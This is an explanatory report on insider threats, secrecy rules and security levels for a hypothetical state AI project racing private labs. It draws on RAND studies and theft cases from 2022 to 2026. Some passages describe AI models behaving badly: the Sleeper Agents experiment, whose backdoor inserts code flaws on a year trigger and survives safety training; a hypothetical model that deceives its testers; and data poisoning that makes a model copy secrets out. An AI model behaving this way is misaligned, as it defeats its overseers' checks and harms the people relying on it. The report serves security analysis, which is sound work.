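# Insider threats and research speed: a secret state AI project against a private rival

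## What would a state AI project be, and which private labs would it race?

In a state AI project, a government would train the most capable AI systems itself, or directly control the people who do, under its own secrecy rules. No government has announced one. Companies build the leading systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. Since 2024, several writers and a commission of the US Congress have proposed that the American government take over this work or start its own project, often arguing that companies cannot keep the technology from foreign spies. A government would vet staff, guard buildings and isolate computers. Those measures also slow researchers down, so a private lab without them might build the next system first.

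### Models, secrets and the rules that guard them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. To make one, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called the model weights, to improve its output. Training takes vast numbers of specialised chips and often months of work, but copying the weights takes about as long as copying any other very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it.

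Developers also guard their algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. An insight might be a way to keep a huge training run stable, or the knowledge that a promising idea fails at scale. Engineers can protect weights by limiting how much data leaves the machines that store them, but that doesn't stop someone from leaving with an insight in their head.

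The insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what their employer trusted them with, on purpose or through carelessness. Governments had rules against it long before computers existed. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see a particular document or system only if their task requires it. Compartmentalisation, or siloing, applies this rule across an organisation by dividing people, information and computers so that each person sees only what their task needs. In an AI project, the team that prepares training data might never learn how another team designs the network.

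An air gap separates a computer network from all outside networks. A researcher behind one cannot download a software library or paste an error message into a commercial chatbot; files come in on physical media, usually after inspection. In the United States, the most sensitive work takes place in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building hardened against eavesdropping, where phones are not allowed. Private labs also have security, which the research institute RAND grades on a five-level scale, but they set most of their own rules.

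Research depends on colleagues sharing information, so a rule that prevents leaks tends to prevent some useful conversation too. The slowdown is the fraction of research speed that a project loses to its security rules. How much the slowdown matters depends on the project's lead, meaning how many months it is ahead of its nearest competitor, and on whether similar rules are slowing that competitor.

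### Absorbing the labs, hiring them or competing with them

A government could absorb the private labs by merger, purchase or seizure. The country's leading researchers would then all work under the same secrecy rules, and the only remaining rivals at the frontier would be foreign.

The government could instead contract the labs, much as it pays Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build military aircraft. The companies keep their owners and most of their habits. Cleared employees train models for the state in closed buildings, while their colleagues go on developing commercial products. The project can draw on the company's ordinary research, which continues at its usual speed. But the government has to trust that state and commercial work stay separate within one firm, sometimes when the same engineer does both in a single week.

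Or the government could run a parallel project, with its own staff and computers, beside private labs that carry on as before. The speed problem is worst in this case, because the state project has to work under clearances and compartments and its competitors mostly don't. Both also recruit from the same small pool, so a researcher frustrated by the air gap can leave for an employer without one. But the government's researchers can read whatever the companies publish and buy whatever they sell, while the companies get little from the state project in return. A parallel project therefore need not fall far behind on anything that becomes public, though it could fall behind on what the private labs keep to themselves.

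The rival may also be foreign. Officials can regulate a domestic lab, buy from it, slow it down or eventually absorb it. They can't do any of this with a foreign lab, which may be bound by another government's secrecy rules. If officials worry that a private lab at home will overtake the state project, they can extend the project's restrictions to the country's private labs. This makes the domestic race more even but slows the whole country relative to its foreign rivals.

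### Proposals and refusals

The best-known case for a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He mainly offers a forecast that the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2027 or 2028. He does not think this requires literal nationalisation. The labs might "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, or join the government and the big cloud companies in a joint venture that resembles defence contracting. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Civilian uses would return to private companies once the most dangerous period was over.

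He welcomes it, without much enthusiasm, first because of the risk of theft. He argues that on the course the labs were on in 2024, China could steal both the weights and the algorithmic breakthroughs, and that probably no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. He also wants an accountable chain of command over what he expects to be the most powerful weapon, and someone able to hold back a dangerous training run when commercial rivals would continue. He considers security alone almost enough reason for a state project. The measures he describes would place severe demands on staff: "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF and less freedom to leave.

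Aschenbrenner shows why the labs would need help from the intelligence agencies, including physical protection for their data centres, but a government could provide that help without owning the labs or running their research. His points about command and safety give more support to a takeover. They rest on a judgement that public institutions would handle such decisions better than chief executives, and he concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent. The merger he prefers would also remove the domestic rival, so the race he has in mind is with China.

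The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a state AI project in its November 2024 annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. Despite the comparison, the proposed mechanism was closer to procurement. The executive branch would get multi-year authority to contract with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and their supplies would get priority under defence rules.

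Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, focused more on the practicalities in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They asked what a government would need to get right if it chose to build one: data centres that can survive sabotage, supply chains that depend less on Chinese components, staff whom adversaries cannot easily recruit or coerce, and checks on whoever ends up in command. Supporters can use the report as a building plan, while sceptics can use it as a list of things that nobody had yet done.

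*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. If a government openly sought a decisive advantage, its rivals would be more likely to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres, than to accept it. The paper predicts that the threat of such sabotage will work as a deterrent between the great powers. If that is right, a secret project has to hide its progress and even its existence as well as its files, which is much harder to do with enormous data centres.

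In 2026 the debate turned to public ownership of AI companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Adam Thierer traces the renewed talk of nationalisation to Anthropic's warning that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. He also describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and reports of preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and the labs about federal shareholdings. A month later, in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five per cent stake for American sovereign funds.

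Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and rejects both. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms try different ones, whereas under government ownership officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would rather address AI's harms through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument suggests that a state monopoly would face delays even without secrecy, because it would try fewer approaches. This applies most to a merger of the labs and much less to a parallel state project, which would leave the private labs competing. Soft nationalisation alone would not create a state project, because a shareholding gives the state dividends and perhaps votes but does not move researchers into air-gapped facilities.

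*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, by the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), calls for the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. It would do so under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman regards the technology as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs, and the question as one of sovereignty. Aschenbrenner would also end the private labs' independence, but he wants the national security state in charge, whereas Ackerman counts the industry's growing place inside that state among the dangers. A government acting on Ackerman's reasons would therefore have little reason to compartmentalise the labs' work, which a government acting on Aschenbrenner's could hardly avoid.

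### Where things stood in December 2026

Public sources do not show whether any government trains frontier models itself. No government has said that it does, and one doing so in secret would have no reason to announce it. In the United States, the large publicly known federal AI programme has a purpose other than training frontier models.

That programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025 and which the Energy Department leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions in the first year, a first supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from consortium partners.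 One project applies AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants, and another is meant to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. The department is also deploying AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, across its national laboratories, according to Dille (2026) in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*.

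The Genesis Mission spreads AI widely among scientists and gets much of the technology from others. It is far more open than a need-to-know programme, and a single funding call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions. But it gives the state computers, staff and working relationships with the labs, all of which a later secret project could use.

The Super Intelligence Force, a newer body, is a task force that coordinates policy rather than a state AI project. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence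 director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

The Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due by mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) describes two further tasks. One is a study by the president's science advisers of AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The other is a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification.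 According to the White House, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The government was already doing more than coordinating. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models, the tests they failed or the legal basis for stopping them, so outsiders cannot tell how much delay the reviews cause.

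In a better-documented case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, in a report that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one source, and that Google's came to a near standstill in November.

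The same sources said that the NSA was considering rules that would extend parts of the state's secrecy system to the companies. Staff doing sensitive cryptographic work would need government clearances, and the agency would get a first look at significant findings. Governments often require clearances from contractors but rarely from people doing theoretical science. The government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from reading it. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking, which he called a special case.

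The NSA disputes part of this account. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency denied that it was slowing advances in technology and said its role was to help the labs protect their "models, research, and people" from foreign intelligence services. In the quoted remarks, it did not deny reviewing unreleased models. Private labs are therefore subject to some state rules, and in cryptography they may soon work under some of the same rules as a state project.

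The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because AI companies abroad could carry out the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." An unnamed critic of the agency, quoted in Geo News, said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the two months were lost in a single line of research and the 90 days describe models as a whole. If a state project applied such restrictions to all of its work, its delay would be directly comparable to the 90-day gap.

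## What could an insider steal, leak or damage?

A government imposes clearances and need-to-know rules largely because of the people it has already let in. An engineer on the project has routine access to a network that a hacker would have to break into, and could copy the model weights, take the ideas behind them or secretly sabotage the next training run.

### How insiders come to do harm

Foreign intelligence services recruit some insiders, usually by offering money or appealing to their existing convictions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI know-how could leak, gives American examples of both. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba because of her political views.

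Instead of recruiting an employee, a patient intelligence service can plant its own agent, trained to be a strong candidate before the job is advertised. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Some false applicants are after wages rather than secrets, such as the North Korean IT workers who have taken remote jobs at many American companies chiefly to earn money for their government.

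The same filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Coercion often starts when an intelligence officer asks an employee for a favour that seems harmless. The officer later explains that it was a crime and threatens to report the employee unless the favours continue. In extreme cases the officer threatens the employee's family.

A disgruntled employee who has lost a promotion or a quarrel may leak or delete files out of revenge, without any foreign contact. A background check at hiring can't detect a grievance that develops five years later. Other insiders act on conscience because they believe their employer is doing something dangerous or illegal.

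Careless insiders can leak secrets without meaning any harm, by describing their work too freely at a conference dinner or answering a friendly stranger's technical questions. Intelligence officers exploit this with a technique they call elicitation, in which they steer an ordinary conversation until the other person volunteers the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider AI researchers especially exposed, because their profession values open discussion and because they may not know which technical details their employer regards as secret. Former employees also have difficulty telling what is secret, since much of what they remember feels to them like general skill.

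### When reporting a danger counts as a leak

Suppose a researcher in a state project discovers that a new model deceives its testers, and she tells a journalist after her managers continue the training anyway. Under the project's security rules she has, like a spy, passed protected information to someone not authorised to have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat anyone who transfers an insight to an unauthorised party as acting without authorisation, even if that person had legitimate access to it. Their list of attacks puts employees who serve a cause in the same entry as employees who take bribes.

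Rule-makers have reasons to ignore an insider's motive. Once a technique appears in a newspaper, rivals can use it whatever the source intended. Security staff can see that a file has moved but not why, and spies would claim good intentions if that excused them. An employee who sees only part of a project may be unaware that colleagues have already dealt with a danger. The Espionage Act of 1917, under which American prosecutors charge both spies and leakers, likewise has no public-interest defence.

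But if leaking secrets to warn the public carries the same penalty as selling them, some people who notice a danger will keep quiet. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents about mass surveillance in 2013. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that one programme he had exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, had been unlawful. He still faces Espionage Act charges and lives in Russia. The US House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. His defenders dispute this, but even on a favourable view he took material that went beyond the programme the court found unlawful. It would be hard to write a rule that excused him entirely, or one that distinguished in advance between the justified part of his disclosure and the rest.

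Governments try to avoid the choice by offering an authorised way to raise concerns. A cleared American employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their measures against insider threats at only the second of their five security levels. This makes sense as security because someone with a credible way to raise an alarm has less reason to go to the press.

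In a state AI project, whoever received the report would need a clearance, independence from the project's leadership and enough technical knowledge to judge whether the model was dangerous. Few people outside the project would have all three, and strict need-to-know rules would reduce their number further.

Staff at private labs sign confidentiality agreements, but breaking one usually leads to dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prison. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. If a government absorbed a lab and classified its research, the lab's employees would risk prosecution for telling an outsider what they had seen.

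### Copying a model, carrying an idea, spoiling a run

An insider could steal a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take nearly two days, long enough for someone to notice, and the security team knows which files to watch. The size gives less protection against an employee who can attach a drive to the right machine, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. A thief with enough chips can use and adapt the stolen model at once, but the copy will lose value when the victim builds its next model.

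Algorithmic insights last longer and leak more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties for judging an insight, and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of what a thief could gain. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core idea in 2017, but the table supposes that one company had kept it secret.

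| Property | What one needs to know | A secret RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much a thief must copy or remember | A few sentences for the idea, far more for working code |
| Access | How many people need it for their jobs | Researchers, training engineers and some of the staff who manage the human raters |
| Medium | Where it is found | Code, internal documents, instructions to raters, people's memories |
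| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | They would see a more helpful model, and could only guess at the method |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other systems | It works on almost any large language model |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful and unknown to others | Useful for many generations of models, though others might find it within a few years |

Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief gains. If RLHF had been kept secret, nearly all of these factors would have worked against its owner. The idea is short, many employees would have needed it, and any rival with a language model could have used it. The study finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants said that even the attention mechanism of the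 transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give figures that suggest how much of its lead a project could lose this way. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. If that average still held, a rival that had none of a state project's techniques from the past year, and got all of them from an insider, could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. A real theft would reduce the computing power by less, because some of the techniques would depend on the project's own machines and the rival would probably have found others by itself.

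A stolen technique is of little use to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, and who would do better to steal the model's weights. The private labs a state project would race against have all three, so they are among the few organisations that could use almost any insight the project lost. They could get it by hiring a member of the project's staff, without receiving any files. The new employee may not realise that advice they give in a meeting came from a classified experiment.

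An insider could sabotage the project without stealing anything, by corrupting training data, deleting saved copies of a half-trained model or introducing a small error that wastes weeks of computing. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of its AI models, and it later sued him for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company denied rumours of much larger losses. A careful saboteur might be harder to catch in a secret project, since fewer colleagues would review the work and a bad result might look like an ordinary failure.

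An insider could also plant a backdoor in the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when its instructions gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment shows that one can survive safety training, but not that an employee could install one unnoticed. Sabotage shortens a project's lead by slowing its work rather than by helping the rival, as theft does, so a government that guarded only against copying would still be exposed to it.

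### What worried RAND's experts

RAND's researchers asked 20 experts how someone might obtain an insight without permission. The work built on an earlier RAND report about model weights. Participants received worksheets for rating possible attacks and defences two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended in person and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

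The experts judged each attack at five levels of attacker. The weakest is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a state that can assign a thousand specialists and $1 billion to a single operation over several years. Insiders are at the middle level, alongside organised cybercriminals. They have less money and expertise than the criminals but already have access. For each attack, the experts judged, yes or no, whether it was feasible and whether defenders could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into two scores from one to five, one for feasibility and one for defence, and used the difference to find where defences looked too weak or unnecessarily strong.

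The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways in, and 38 of them come from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones are elicitation, former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place. Most of the new vectors work because people can say, show or overhear an insight. The catalogue also includes AI coding assistants that can read a company's whole codebase and may show researchers code from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

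Participants consistently ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets through people) above the other threats. They also judged several attacks feasible even for the weakest attacker, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, tricking staff and approaching former employees. These attacks work mainly because someone inside makes a mistake, so a project that spends heavily on defending against elite spies could still lose secrets to unskilled attackers.

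A high score means that many participants thought an attack feasible, not that it happens often or does great damage. Of the 20 participants, three specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Professional background affected some answers: former intelligence people mostly considered costly physical protection essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. Participants also worked from a list that RAND had largely drawn up beforehand. The study is about the loss of secrets and covers sabotage only where the two overlap, so readers cannot use its ranking to judge whether theft or sabotage is the greater threat to a state project.

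At least one later case resembles an attack the experts added. In October 2026, federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used. The charge was unproven when these reports appeared. If it is true, an employee with a $14 device could have listened to the company's most sensitive discussions without accessing its network.

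### The record in companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Prosecutors later put the number at more than 1,000. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. He took no model weights. According to the indictment, Ding copied text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

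While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China to train large models. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding went on a "marketing spree" in search of investors and advertised the technology there. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and FBI agents broke down his front door the following month.

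The prosecution and defence disagreed about the Google engineer's intent. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice pointed to his application for a Chinese government talent programme, in which he wrote of bringing China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them."

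In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about Ding's intentions towards the Chinese government but upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

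The government continued to treat the case as a national security issue. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor that had given the company start-up money in return for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). But on the evidence that survived the judge's review, Ding looks more like an ambitious man who wanted a head start for his own business than a recruited spy. A security programme designed to catch people working for foreign handlers could overlook someone like him. He spent a year uploading files at one of the world's most technically capable companies, and a more careful thief might have gone undetected for longer.

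Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take with him to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

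xAI tried again, and in June she dismissed the suit for good. It had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. If asking them were enough for liability, she reasoned, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they discussed a candidate's earlier work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes the ruling). The separate case against Li turns on what he himself did. For a state project, her reasoning means that ordinary trade-secret law offers weak protection against a rival that recruits its researchers. A government would have to rely on the criminal law of classified information, or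 on limits to where former staff may work.

The Financial Times report that Constantin summarises also describes outsiders targeting employees. Prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the US military. This case, the device at OpenAI and an affair at the chipmaker Nvidia helped make state espionage a concern in Silicon Valley. A stalker who learns where an engineer lives and whom they meet can more easily bribe or threaten them.

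### The record among cleared staff

Government agencies vet their staff far more thoroughly, but they have also lost huge amounts of material. Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2017 under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors said he stole them out of anger over a workplace dispute. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for offenses involving child abuse images.

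The CIA's internal review found that the unit had shared administrator passwords, had no effective control over removable drives and had not divided most of its sensitive cyberweapons into compartments. The review also concluded that the agency might still not have known about the loss if the thief had passed the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard when the FBI arrested him in 2023. He had posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to a Discord chat group, apparently to impress his friends there. An air force investigation found that some of his superiors had seen him read intelligence he did not need for his job and had failed to report all they knew. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Neither he nor Schulte was paid by a foreign power, and Snowden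 said he acted on conscience. Vetting for debts and foreign contacts would not have flagged any of the three.

The fullest count of older cases comes from PERSEREC, the US defence department's personnel security research centre. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people, about three a year. An earlier edition, from 2008, found that divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause, had overtaken money as the most common motive among people who began spying after 1990. Herbig used published sources, so her figures leave out spies who were never caught and those the government dealt with in secret.

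There is no clean comparison of how often vetted government staff and the staff of private labs betray secrets. Companies may dismiss a thief quietly to avoid alarming investors, while agencies may classify the whole affair. The offences also differ. A document that would be a state secret in a government project is a trade secret in a company, and leaking general know-how to a competitor may be no crime at all. The two workforces differ enormously in size, and nobody publishes how many lab employees can reach the important secrets. Stricter monitoring also distorts the counts, because an organisation that looks harder can find more thieves even if it has fewer.

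A national average would be a poor guide to the risk at a state AI project, because foreign services would concentrate on the people with the most valuable secrets. About four million Americans are eligible to see classified information, with three known espionage cases a year. At that rate, a project with 2,000 staff could expect one case about every 670 years. The Manhattan Project, which also held highly valuable secrets, employed several Soviet spies at once, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

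## How well protected are private labs now, and what would a state project add?

A company may be able to stop a resentful employee or a criminal gang but have no defence against a foreign intelligence service that targets it. RAND's security scale distinguishes these attackers by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Private labs are currently about halfway up the scale. A state project would presumably aim for the top two levels, where the rules also affect researchers' lives outside work.

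### Attackers from $1,000 to $1 billion

RAND created the scale for model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights. A system at a given level should stop the attacker in the same row of the table. Each budget is an upper limit for one operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
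| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An operation's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but there are only a handful at level 5. A lab secured to level 4 could therefore withstand a foreign agency's routine efforts and still lose its secrets if that agency's government made the lab a priority. A state AI project would have to assume that foreign governments would make it a priority.

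RAND also defines its highest security level more tentatively. A level 4 system can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading agencies, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

RAND first includes insiders at level 3, alongside criminal syndicates, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures needed overlap only partly, so a lab could be well protected against level 3 hackers but poorly protected against its own staff. Employees planted or recruited by a foreign service are harder to defend against, and RAND mostly addresses them at levels 4 and 5.

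Level 3 also covers industrial spies. A state project worried only about theft by a private lab would need little more than that, plus some way of dealing with staff who leave to join the rival. Higher levels are meant for foreign states, so the strictest and slowest rules would mainly protect the project from them rather than from the domestic lab it was racing.

An organisation can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. They warn against using the levels as a compliance checklist. The measures listed for each level roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion on what that level would require.

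### Where the private labs stand

Outside estimates suggest that the labs have risen about one security level since early 2025. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though a few might have begun on level 4 and some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about a year later, described the frontier companies as broadly at level 3.

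The newest estimate is slightly less favourable. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

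Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had conceded much of RAND's criticism in its August risk report. There it described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer met the standard it considered adequate for its more capable models.

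Different people with different information made these judgements, so part of the apparent rise may be due to who was judging. Also, the December assessments measured the protection of weights, so a lab could score a 3 even if hundreds of employees could open a document containing its best training methods.

The labs' own statements and press reports describe some of their security measures. OpenAI divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and applies different access rules to public and private meeting rooms, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times article from November 2026. It has hired from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, and says that it vets personnel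 strictly, controls their access and monitors them for signs of insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a set of weights unnoticed, and it lets only approved programs run on company machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the company's February 2026 risk report for both controls. The approved-programs rule meets a level 4 requirement, but the limit on outgoing data falls short of one. Level 4 calls for enforcement in hardware, and Anthropic enforces the limit in the network's settings, which an intruder might change. Neither control does much to stop someone from leaking an insight that fits in a few sentences.

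Google DeepMind has the resources of its parent company, Google. Thiergart noted that most people regard Google as a leader in security, but she also pointed to its failure to stop Linwei Ding.

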